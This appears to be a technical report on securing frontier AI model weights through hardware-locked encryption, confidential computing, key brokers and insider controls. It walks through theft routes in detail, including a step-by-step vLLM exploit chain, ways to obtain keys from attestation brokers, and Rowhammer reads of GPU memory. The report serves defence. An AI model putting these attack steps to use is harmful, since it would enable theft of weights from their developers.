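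Encrypting the data on those wires was slow at the time. Zuo and colleagues simulated a GPU whose memory bus carried more than 160 GB per second, while a typical encryption engine could encrypt about 8 GB per second. Six engines could encrypt 48 GB per second, less than a third of what the bus could carry. Encryption cut the speed of matrix multiplication by 45% to 54%. They proposed encrypting only the most influential weights, which made the GPU 1.34 to 1.4 times as fast as with full encryption.

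On the H100, NVIDIA encrypts the PCIe link but leaves the GPU's memory (HBM) in plaintext. Encrypting the link adds much less overhead than encrypting the memory would, because weights cross PCIe when the server loads the model, whereas the GPU rereads them from HBM for as long as it serves users. The memory bus is also inside the package, where an attacker can't easily attach a probe.

A snooper on the PCIe link now records each GPU's 62.5 GB as ciphertext, plus the unencrypted command headers and the timing of transfers. Gu and colleagues say that encryption makes reconstructing a model this way "more challenging", but they don't claim that it is impossible. Timing and size might still reveal part of the model's architecture, but a thief would also need the weights to run the model.

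### When a closed route reopens

Encryption closes these routes only if no plaintext copy of the weights survives elsewhere. Copies may remain on the training systems, and researchers and engineers create more when they test models or convert them into smaller formats. A thief who finds one of these copies doesn't need to break the encryption. RAND's advice to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems therefore still matters after encryption. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* adds that developers should store weights on secure servers and never on local devices.

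The operator must also keep the keys apart from the files. With the hardware lock, the storage server never has the data key. Other systems described as "encrypted at rest" may not provide this separation. *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights, and one common form is a disk that encrypts everything written to it. Such a disk protects against someone who steals it while it is switched off. But once the server has unlocked the disk, it decrypts data for any authorised program, so a thief who has taken over the server can copy the plaintext.

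Separating the keys from the files helps little if the same person administers both. In NVIDIA's division of roles, whoever controls key release does not, by default, administer the host or the virtual machine. This closes the route to the weights through people who only run the servers, but leaves open the one through people who can release keys.

Finally, confidential mode has to be on. An H100 can also run without it, and the host can change the setting through its management tools. According to Gu and colleagues, a change takes effect only after the GPU's next reset, so an administrator who enables the mode but forgets the reset leaves the GPU unprotected. The broker should refuse to release the key unless the attestation report shows that confidential mode is on. Without that check, the developer is relying on the host to have configured the machine honestly.

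### Sorting RAND's 38 attack routes

RAND lists 38 routes for stealing a model, in nine categories. It included a route if there was evidence of real-world use, or if experts considered it real or likely. RAND did not rate the routes by how encryption affects them, so the sorting here is a judgement, and it assumes that all the conditions above are met.

A theft route is closed if it yields only ciphertext, so the thief needs another route to get the key. It is narrowed if it can still reach plaintext or a key, but works against fewer machines or people than before. It is untouched if encryption makes little difference to it.

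| RAND category | Closed | Costlier | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 0 | 5 | 2 |
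| Supply chain attacks | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Human intelligence | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 10 |

Encryption closes two of the 38 routes on RAND's list, eavesdropping and the theft of less secure copies of the data. The count is low partly because most entries describe how a thief gets in, and encryption changes what the thief finds once inside.

RAND lists attacks with zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about yet. With the lock, a zero-day in the storage server is no longer enough to steal the model, and the thief needs a flaw in the CVM, the KMS or the GPU's firmware. A storage technician also no longer has anything usable to sell, so a thief who relies on bribery has to find someone who can release the key. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. An attacker who uses it on a backup administrator's laptop now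 gets only ciphertext, but may get the key by using it on the laptop of whoever manages the key broker.

The untouched group includes all five AI-specific routes. Two, extraction and distillation, use the model's outputs. The other three are flaws in machine-learning software, tampering with that software's supply chain, and prompts that cause the server to execute code. All three can put the attacker's code inside the CVM, next to the plaintext.

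Encryption also doesn't stop side channels or attacks that defeat the hardware's physical protection. NVIDIA explicitly excludes both from its protection, although link encryption does hinder side channels that depend on bus traffic. An army that seizes the data center has the running accelerators, the staff and plenty of time. The last two routes are pressure on the organisation as a whole and access that the organisation has approved. In both cases, the organisation can unlock the weights for the thief.

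Some of these placements are debatable. The key broker is an access control system, so someone could reasonably count the four attacks on access control as untouched, which would change the totals to 2, 22 and 14. The totals also don't measure risk, because the routes differ widely in how often attackers use them and how much skill they require. The overall pattern is more informative than the exact count. Encryption forces most attackers to aim at a small number of targets, which then need much better protection than the rest of the network.

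### Copy now, decrypt later

A thief can fit the whole terabyte of ciphertext on one ordinary disk, so storing it in the hope of decrypting it later costs almost nothing. The thief benefits if the key leaks or someone breaks the cryptography while the model is still worth having.

Whether a thief can decrypt the weights later depends on what they recorded. Someone who steals a backup has the encrypted weights and perhaps the wrapped data key. If the KMS wraps keys with AES, as is common, they can't decrypt the weights unless a key leaks or AES itself is broken.

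The host is in a better position because it carries the messages between the key broker and the CVM. The broker encrypts the data key with the CVM's temporary public key, and the host can record both the public key and the encrypted data key. Calculating the private key from the public one is impractical because it requires solving a hard mathematical problem. If someone solves that problem in ten years, the host can use its recording to calculate the temporary private key, recover the data key and decrypt the terabyte.

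A host that records the PCIe link can also decrypt the weights later if the recording includes the exchange that set up the session keys and the host breaks the key-exchange method.

A hardware lock therefore uses cryptography for several jobs, and a breakthrough would affect them differently.

| Job | Usual methods | What a thief gains by breaking it | Does an old recording help? |
|---|---|---|---|
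| Encrypting weights in storage and on PCIe | AES | The weights | Yes |
| Delivering the data key and agreeing session keys | Elliptic curves, RSA or ML-KEM | The key, and with it the weights | Yes |
| Signing attestation reports | Elliptic curves, RSA or ML-DSA | The ability to pose as approved hardware | No, the broker must still be releasing the key |

A single recorded key exchange can be enough to expose the data key that encrypts the weights. Every server that loads the model goes through a new exchange for the same data key, so a large fleet produces thousands of them. If a developer moves to a stronger exchange method in 2027 but keeps the old data key, an exchange recorded in 2026 could still expose that key, which would also decrypt ciphertext stolen after the move. The developer should therefore re-encrypt the weights under a new data key when it changes methods, though this can't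 protect copies already stolen.

### AES-256 looks safe

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a shortened version of AES, found with its Mythos Preview model. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten for AES-128 and fourteen for AES-256. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the attack covers seven rounds of AES-128 and improves on the best previous result, from 2013. It requires 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which are data blocks the attacker picks and gets the victim to encrypt.

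A one-terabyte model contains 62.5 billion 16-byte AES blocks, or about 2^36. The attack would need roughly 6.5 × 10^20 times as many, and someone who has stolen a finished file can't choose any of them. So this result doesn't help a thief with encrypted weights, and wouldn't even without the seven extra rounds in AES-256.

Quantum computers are not much of a threat to AES-256 either, as far as anyone knows. The standard quantum search method would reduce the work of guessing a key from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still out of reach. AES-256, which protects the bulk of the data, is therefore the least worrying part of the scheme.

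### Doubts about elliptic curves and RSA

Public-key methods are more vulnerable. A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, so governments were already planning to replace them. In December 2026, the NSA's warning about undisclosed discoveries by AI companies raised the possibility that some public-key methods are weak even without a quantum computer. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some in wide use on secure websites. In the guidance, the NSA doesn't say that anyone has broken them.

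The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda considers the list a strong hint and concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He considers RSA and the larger P-384 curve possible stopgaps. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA reported no major advance in quantum hardware.

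Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced that the NSA's choices point to a new attack. The agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same choices would appear in the new document either way. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, similarly notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, and leaving out the others doesn't mean they are insecure.

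These are interpretations of public wording, but at least one commenter knows more. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who said that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which is broader than Valsorda's reading. His comments make the warning hard to dismiss as routine, but they give no technical detail, so they don't settle which methods are weak.

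Developers can replace 256-bit curves before this argument is settled, since they will have to replace them eventually anyway. If Valsorda is right, a host that recorded a key exchange over such a curve may not need to wait for a quantum computer to break it.

### What the lattice results changed

The main replacements are ML-KEM, for establishing keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The US standards agency NIST maintains both (NIST, 2026). Both schemes depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and use lattices with extra algebraic structure to make calculations efficient. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack that exploits this structure.

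CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the ML-KEM or ML-DSA standards. Against them, it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

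The attack matters because of how its running time grows. CIRG gives the running time as roughly *n* to the power of (*c* × log *n*), where *n* is the size of each structured component and *c* depends on the number of components. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *n* = 256, or 2^8, so the attack would take about 2^(64*c*) steps. CIRG's estimate implies that *c* is well above 16. If researchers reduced it to 2, the attack would take around 2^128 steps, and below that it would start to matter in practice. Nobody has shown that such a reduction is possible, but CIRG expects the attack to improve.

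The new attack's advantage appears as *n* grows. The standards have some protection from it because they keep *n* fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding components. Ryan (2026) makes a similar point in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* and advises organisations already using ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys or ciphers is more likely to cause a leak than the attack is.

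NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It also told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. This is compatible with Ryan's advice, since NIST is mainly urging organisations to replace older methods and Ryan is addressing those that have already done so.

The lattice results don't affect the stored file of encrypted weights, because AES doesn't use lattices. They could help a host that records a key exchange based on ML-KEM, but only once a much better attack and a large quantum computer both exist. A developer worried about that risk can follow CIRG's advice to use the highest security level the application supports and to combine methods based on different mathematics, so that a thief has to break both. If 256-bit elliptic curves really are weak, though, pairing one with ML-KEM adds less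 protection than it appears to.

Replacing the signature methods is less urgent for copies already stolen, because a forged attestation report can't decrypt an old recording. A forged report works only while a broker still releases the key. But replacing the signature methods could take longer, because the H100's identity key is in the chip's fuses. If the method behind that key failed, a software update might not be enough, and the operator might have to replace the accelerators. According to Matishak and Martin, a US executive order from June 2026 requires high-value systems to adopt post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031.

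## Insiders and compromised software at the points of decryption

The second of the six premises is that the people who control decryption are loyal and that no attacker controls their accounts or the software they rely on. Encryption leaves fewer people worth bribing, so a thief can afford to offer each of them much more.

### Who can cause decryption

The table assumes a basic setup in which each person can do their own job without a colleague's approval.

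| Role | What one disloyal person can do alone | Where they need someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Key-broker administrator | Change the release policy so that the KMS decrypts for their own machine | Getting the ciphertext, if they can't access storage |
| Approver of trusted software | Put a program that exports weights on the approved list | Starting that program, if other people run the servers |
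| Builder or signer | Hide export code in a genuine release | Getting the new measurement onto the approved list |
| Engineer with debugging access | Copy weights out of a running CVM | Getting an image approved that allows such access |
| Vendor's firmware signer | Sign firmware that leaks memory | Getting the operator to install it |

Most of the obstacles in the last column are weak. The operator may store ciphertext with less care because it is encrypted, and a colleague who expects a routine update will probably approve one.

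NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties. The platform operator runs the host machines but never gets the keys or readable weights. The model provider supplies the contents of the CVM and sets the conditions for releasing the key. A key-release authority keeps the list of approved measurements and configures the KMS.

This separation protects the companies from each other, but it does much less to stop a disloyal employee of the developer, since the developer both supplies the software and sets the conditions for releasing the key to that software. If the developer is also the key-release authority, one company controls everything except the host. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider or a compromised key-release administrator.

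Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, whether through hacking or with an insider's help. The system should therefore withstand a disloyal storage or network engineer, but it can't withstand someone who decides what runs inside the TEE or who can edit the key policy.

When the KMS belongs to the cloud provider, some of the provider's staff are also potential insider threats. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the provider could bypass the security policies and use the KMS to decrypt the weights.

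### Two approvals and split keys

The simplest defence against a corrupt administrator is to require a second person's approval for any change to the release policy or the list of approved software. The KMS has to enforce this itself, because the administrator can skip a rule that exists only in a ticketing system. Switching the rule off also has to require a second person's approval, or the administrator could do it alone.

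Two approvers can still collude, and one attacker can take over both their accounts. The second approver may also not know what they are approving, because a measurement made with the common SHA-384 function is a string of 96 hexadecimal characters that doesn't show what the program does. Two approvals give much more protection if the second approver has examined the program independently.

An organisation can also split the key so that no administrator has all of it. Secret sharing does this with simple geometry. Suppose the key is 7. Choose a random slope, say 3, and draw the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Then give each of three administrators one point on it:

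- (1, 10)
- (2, 13)
- (3, 16)

Any two administrators can draw the line and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One administrator alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do the arithmetic with very large numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

If the administrators combine their shares on an ordinary computer, that computer becomes a new decryption point. It is better to give the shares to separate key brokers run by different teams. Each broker checks the attestation independently and sends its share to the CVM, which reassembles the key. An administrator who corrupts one broker can release only one share. With three brokers, the system keeps working if one fails.

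A bad program on the approved list can still get the key, because honest brokers will send their shares to any program that passes the check. Splitting the key therefore adds little protection against such a program if one person maintains the list for all the brokers. The key also has to exist in one piece when the developer first encrypts the weights. Unless that happens in protected hardware, whoever runs the encryption can keep a copy of the key.

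Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every time the KMS is used to decrypt weights. Logging takes few resources and may deter an employee who expects to be caught. But if the log reveals a theft only after it has happened, the developer can't get the weights back.

### When the approved program is malicious

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. Suppose a disloyal engineer adds a few lines of code to the inference server to send out pieces of the weights disguised as performance logs. The new version has a new measurement, which the approver adds to the list in a normal update. The broker verifies that the chip is genuine, the signature is valid, the challenge is fresh and the measurement is approved. It then releases the key as designed, and the server starts leaking the weights.

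An attacker who controls the engineer's workstation or the server that builds the program doesn't need the engineer to be disloyal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for this kind of attack. They cite a 2016 conference talk whose speakers found that build tools for Intel's SGX enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced the tools with malicious ones.

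Reproducible builds help against a corrupt builder. One party builds the program and publishes the result, and the others build it from the same source and compare, so any code the builder secretly added shows up as a difference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every step has to be reproducible, which usually means compiling the program, assembling the container image and packaging it for the TEE. If that isn't possible, analysts can use specialised tools to compare the finished program with the source code, but this is slower and less certain.

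A reproducible build reproduces whatever is in the source, including a backdoor or a bug. Comparing builds also won't reveal tampering if everyone uses the same compromised compiler. Someone still has to read the code, and the two threat models differ on who should. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that all parties must be able to audit the source of the program in the TEE. NVIDIA says that in practice the parties can rely on signed files, measured builds and agreed rules, and that high-assurance deployments may still need source review or reproducible builds. For frontier weights the stricter position seems right, because an audit costs little compared with the value of the model.

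A public log of approved software makes it harder to approve software secretly. The broker releases keys only to software whose measurement appears in an append-only log, so a corrupt approver has to leave a permanent record. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash covers every entry. Anyone who saved an earlier version of that hash can detect whether the log's operator has removed or changed an entry. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that it contains a particular entry. Apple uses a public log for the server software of its Private Cloud Compute service and lets outside researchers inspect that software.

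Somebody has to watch the log, and thieves may have taken the weights before that person notices anything. An unfamiliar hash is also hard to interpret unless observers can inspect the program behind it. Developers may not want to publish their inference code, which can contain valuable engineering. They could show the code to a few outside auditors and publish only the hashes, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

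An approved measurement can also cover less than an administrator expects. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers. The company measures each virtual machine when it starts, but Kubernetes adds the containers later. Two containers with different programs therefore have the same attestation if they run on the same virtual machine. A broker that checked only the launch measurement would give the model's key to either container, even one that a rogue developer had written to extract the weights.

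Confidential AI sells a system that also checks the container's identity and startup options. The options matter because a legitimate program may have a troubleshooting setting that writes out its data.

### When the approved program has a flaw

A legitimate program can be nearly as dangerous if it has a bug that lets outsiders run their own code. vLLM is an open-source inference server, the program that accepts users' requests and runs the model. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* reports more than 3 million vLLM downloads a month. On 2 February 2026, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published an entry on a serious flaw in vLLM, *CVE-2026-22778*.

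Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model uses vLLM 0.14.0, one of the affected versions, and the model accepts video. The developer has built the software honestly, signed it and put its measurement on the approved list. An attack would go like this:

1. The server starts normally. The broker releases the data key, and the CVM decrypts the weights and loads them into its eight GPUs.
2. The attacker sends an invalid image. vLLM replies with an error message that contains a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory to make attacks harder, and this leak reduces the number of positions to try from about 4 billion to about 8.
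3. The attacker sends a link to a video made of JPEG2000 images. The decoder keeps brightness data in a large area of memory and colour data in smaller ones. The attacker's file tells it to write the brightness data into a colour area, and the decoder doesn't check whether the data fits.
4. The excess data overwrites neighbouring memory, including an address that tells the program which function to run. The server then runs the attacker's command.

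The attacker now has the inference server's access to the model. vLLM has to load the weights, so code with its permissions can normally copy them. The encrypted link and the GPU's firewall don't prevent this, because they keep out the host, and the attacker's commands come from inside the CVM.

One server holds 500 GB, half the model. The second server runs the same software, so the same attack should yield the other half. The attacker would still have to move the full terabyte past any limits on outgoing traffic. But if the loader has left the 32-byte data key in memory, the attacker can take that instead and use it to decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted model.

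The attacker may be able to get the key even if the loader erased it. With enough privileges inside the CVM, they can create their own temporary key pair and request a new attestation report from the CPU. The report will contain the approved measurements, because the machine started with the approved software. A broker that is still online would then encrypt the data key for the attacker. Keeping the KMS offline after start-up prevents this, and so does denying the inference server permission to request reports.

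According to GitLab, a default vLLM installation doesn't require a login, and on servers that require an API key, the attack can work before vLLM checks the key. Servers without a video model are not affected. OX Security warned that the flaw could let attackers take full control of a server and steal its data, but it did not describe a known theft of weights. Frontier developers may use their own inference software, but that software has to do the same complicated jobs, such as decoding files from strangers, and fewer outsiders have examined it.

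### Patches, old versions and smaller programs

vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1 by removing the addresses from error messages and updating the video software. But Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* describes another flaw in that same version. For two families of models, vLLM ignored a setting that should have stopped it from running code supplied with the model, so a malicious model package could take over the server. This was left over from an incomplete fix for earlier flaws.

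NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* describes one of those earlier flaws. Versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0 could run code hidden in a model's files while the server was starting, before any user had sent a request. The launch measurement covers the loader but not the model's files, which arrive later. Encryption that detects tampering stops an outsider from changing those files, but an employee who prepares the model package could still add code to it. The CVM would run that code next to the weights, and its measurement would not change. The developer can prevent this by using a file format that holds only numbers and by checking every other file against a separately approved hash.

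Other inference software has had similar problems:

- In 2025 the security company Wiz found a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that the attack began with a minor information leak, and lists theft of AI models among the possible results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* reports that an attacker could take complete control remotely without logging in. NVIDIA released a patch.
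- In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a flaw in LMCache, a program that stores intermediate results so that inference servers can reuse them. It affected installations whose multiprocess server was reachable over a network, and there was no fix yet.

After a patch is installed, the broker must also stop accepting the old version, because any vulnerable version on its approved list puts the weights at risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which the attacker deliberately starts an outdated program that is still approved. The host is well placed to do this because it can start vLLM 0.14.0 on its own machine, let the broker release the key, and then send the malicious video itself.

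Operators have a reason to delay removing old versions, because once a version is removed, a server that restarts before its upgrade won't get the key. If the broker checks attestation only at start-up, removal doesn't affect servers that are already running, so the operator has to restart those too. Updates can also be slow to reach products that include someone else's code. According to NVD, Red Hat added three more security notices about the February flaw in vLLM at the end of June.

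A smaller program has fewer places for such flaws. The vLLM attack relied on two libraries for handling images and video, which a model that accepts only text doesn't need. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty software image, adding only the necessary libraries and auditing those. A developer whose model does accept video could decode it in a separate virtual machine that has no weights, and pass only the resulting pixels to the inference server. An attacker who exploited the decoder would then need a second flaw to reach the model.

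This can go only so far because the CVM still needs an operating system, NVIDIA's driver and the CUDA libraries, parts of which are closed source.

### Debugging access and vendor firmware

Engineers like to log in to a malfunctioning server. If they can do so inside the CVM, anyone who takes over one of their laptops may be able to copy the weights. TEEs normally block breakpoints and other debugging tools, but many have a debug mode that allows them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a program can decrypt the weights in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE. The broker should therefore refuse any machine that reports debug mode, and engineers should debug with worthless test weights.

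The safest software image for handling real weights has no remote login and no command shell. Engineers then have to diagnose problems from logs they designed in advance, which makes some faults much harder to fix and creates pressure for exceptions. An emergency image with remote login is as dangerous as any other approved program that can export weights. Logs and crash reports also need checking, because a copy of the program's memory can include weights or keys. Removing the shell does not stop an attacker who gets in through a software flaw and brings their own tools.

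The chip vendor's firmware is the software the developer controls least. An attacker inside NVIDIA, Intel or AMD could plant a flaw in it, and the chip would accept the firmware because the vendor's signature was genuine. If the vendor also published matching reference values, attestation would pass. Whether one employee could do this alone depends on the vendor's internal controls, which customers can't easily check. Customers also can't rebuild closed-source firmware to see if it matches the source.

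A developer can wait before installing new firmware, in case someone finds a problem with it, but waiting also delays security fixes. For SL5, RAND recommends a team of experts who look for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights. Such a team might find a planted flaw, though a competent saboteur would make it look like an ordinary mistake.

### Linwei Ding and other insiders

The best-documented case of insider theft at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that coordinates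 thousands of chips, and a custom network card. The department doesn't mention model weights.

Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, this evaded the software that Google used to detect leaks.

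Google noticed the copying only in December 2023, about a year and a half after it began, when Ding allegedly uploaded more files to a second account. Jones, reporting on the indictment for The Register, writes that Ding told an investigator the files were a record of his work and signed a promise to delete them. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google cut off his access on 29 December. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Google acted after learning that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in China. By then Ding had been running the competing company for months.

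In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), which makes it worrying that Google didn't notice it for so long.

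Encryption would not have stopped Ding from taking design documents, because engineers have to read them to do their jobs. A hardware lock would not have protected them either, since it covers only weights. Restricting access might have helped more. Ding's lawyers said that over 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, though the lawyers had an interest in making Google look careless.

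Weights are easier to protect in this respect because hardly anyone needs to read them. A terabyte is also too much to paste into a notes app, as Ding did. But his method would have worked for a 256-bit key, which is only 64 hexadecimal characters. A KMS that never shows its keys to anyone, including administrators, closes this route.

One prosecution is weak evidence of how common insider theft is, particularly as a more careful thief might never have been caught. The two leaks that RAND cites did involve weights. Meta had given its model to approved researchers before a copy appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed his company's leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies had handed out weights that the recipients could copy. With a hardware lock, those recipients could have run the model without getting a readable file, and anyone who wanted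 to leak it would have had to attack the machine.

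## Reading decrypted weights from accelerator memory

Each of the sixteen accelerators holds 62.5 GB of decrypted weights while the model runs. The third premise is that the chip doesn't leak these weights. An attacker who can run programs on the chip might read them with software, someone near the chip might measure its emissions, and someone who owns it can take it apart.

On unprotected hardware, an administrator may be able to copy the decrypted weights without an attack. In small devices such as cameras and drones, the CPU and the accelerator often share one memory. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) loaded three small models on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, located the weights, and copied every byte using ordinary administrator rights. A GPU with its own memory can be vulnerable too. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), earlier research showed that a host with a modified driver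 can copy HBM contents over PCIe while the link is idle, without interrupting the model. The H100's firewall is meant to block such reads in confidential mode, so an attacker has to get around it.

### Software on the same chip

An attacker might read decrypted weights from accelerator memory using Rowhammer, which exploits a physical weakness of memory chips. The chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row over and over makes charge leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The attacker reads only their own row, so ordinary access checks don't stop them.

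A flipped bit can break the separation between programs, although it doesn't reveal any weights by itself. A GPU gives each program its own set of addresses and uses page tables to translate them into physical locations, so a program can reach only the locations its page tables point to. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that these tables are stored in the GPU's own memory, where Rowhammer can change them. They steered a page table onto a row with a weak cell, then flipped a bit so that one of the table's entries pointed to another page table. Their program could then edit its own translations and read or write anywhere in the GPU's memory.

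They did this on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, with error correction switched off. They found 34 bits they could flip in six of the card's memory banks, and nine of those bits were in useful positions. Finding each useful bit took about three hours, and the attack then took 17 seconds on average.

To test what an attacker could steal, Lin and colleagues had a second program perform 1,000 key exchanges with ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, and recovered the private key in 44. The success rate was low because each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. Weights stay there far longer, so they are a much easier target.

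In another test, they copied about 16 GB of weights from a running language-model server in a minute and a half. At that speed, copying one accelerator's 62.5 GB would take about six minutes. They used the copied weights only to identify the model's family, by comparing each layer's statistics with those of known models, and did not rebuild a working model from them.

This attack requires running code on the same GPU as the model. Someone serving a trillion-parameter model has no reason to share its GPUs with strangers, and an attacker who has already broken into the inference server can read the weights without Rowhammer. The attack is more useful against a developer who tries to isolate programs from each other within one system. For example, a developer might deny a video decoder access to the weights but run it on the same GPU for speed. On a vulnerable card, an attacker who takes over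 the decoder could use Rowhammer to reach the weights.

Lin and colleagues also used their control of the GPU to take over the host's operating system. This gives an attacker little extra against a hardware lock, which is already designed for a hostile host. They list the attack's effect on a GPU in confidential mode as unknown.

### How GPUThor gets past error correction

Error correction on these cards stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. This seemed to solve the problem, because *GPUHammer* (2025), the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU, had produced only single flips. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA responded in July 2025 that error correction "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". Error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card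 by up to 10%, and some cloud providers leave it off by default.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that error correction is not enough. The memory's built-in defence detects rows that are read unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. Earlier attacks evaded it by also reading decoy rows, about as often as the rows that did the damage. GPUThor reads the damaging rows much more often and still evades the defence. On the A6000, this raised the number of bit flips per gigabyte from 16 to 114,488, enough that two or three sometimes land in the same 16 bytes.

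The researchers then turned on error correction and attacked four memory banks. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. The missed error had three flipped bits, which the card handled as a single-bit error. Its correction flipped a fourth bit, and the card continued to use the corrupted data.

Even a detected error can help an attacker, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it shuts down. Lin and colleagues used this delay to take over a host that lacked the usual protection against devices writing to the CPU's memory. The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

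At the speed of the earlier copying test, a thief could copy less than 2 MB of weights in 10 milliseconds. To copy more, the thief would need an undetected error, which leaves the card running, and the researchers found only one such error.

Most accelerators for frontier models use HBM instead of GDDR6. The tests so far cover only older HBM chips.

| Chip | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | 72,768 to 377,552 flips per GB, error correction off |
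| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 114,488 flips per GB; attack also worked with error correction on |
| A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 | GDDR6 or GDDR6X | No flips |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips |
| H100, B200, B300 | HBM3 or HBM3e | Not tested in these studies |

The A100 result comes from *GPUHammer* and covers four memory banks. The A30 result comes from Lin and colleagues, who tested 1 GB of memory on each of the cards that showed no flips. They say these cards may have a different built-in defence that requires a more sophisticated attack, or may not be vulnerable. HBM3 also has error correction inside the memory chips, but researchers have defeated that kind of protection on CPU memory.

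None of the published work cited here shows that Rowhammer can steal weights from a data-center accelerator. But the negative results are weak evidence that these accelerators are safe, because GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips on the A6000 as the first attack had just over a year earlier. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's security notice indicates that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

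### Measuring what the chip gives off

Changing a bit in a register takes a little energy, and the changing current creates a weak electromagnetic field. A probe near the chip therefore picks up a signal that depends partly on the numbers in the calculation.

Suppose an attacker knows the input to a multiplication and wants to find out whether the weight is 3 or 5. The chip writes the product into an empty register, and the signal is stronger when the product has more 1s in binary.

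| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Product if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9, or 1001 (two 1s) | 15, or 1111 (four 1s) |
| 5 | 15, or 1111 (four 1s) | 25, or 11001 (three 1s) |

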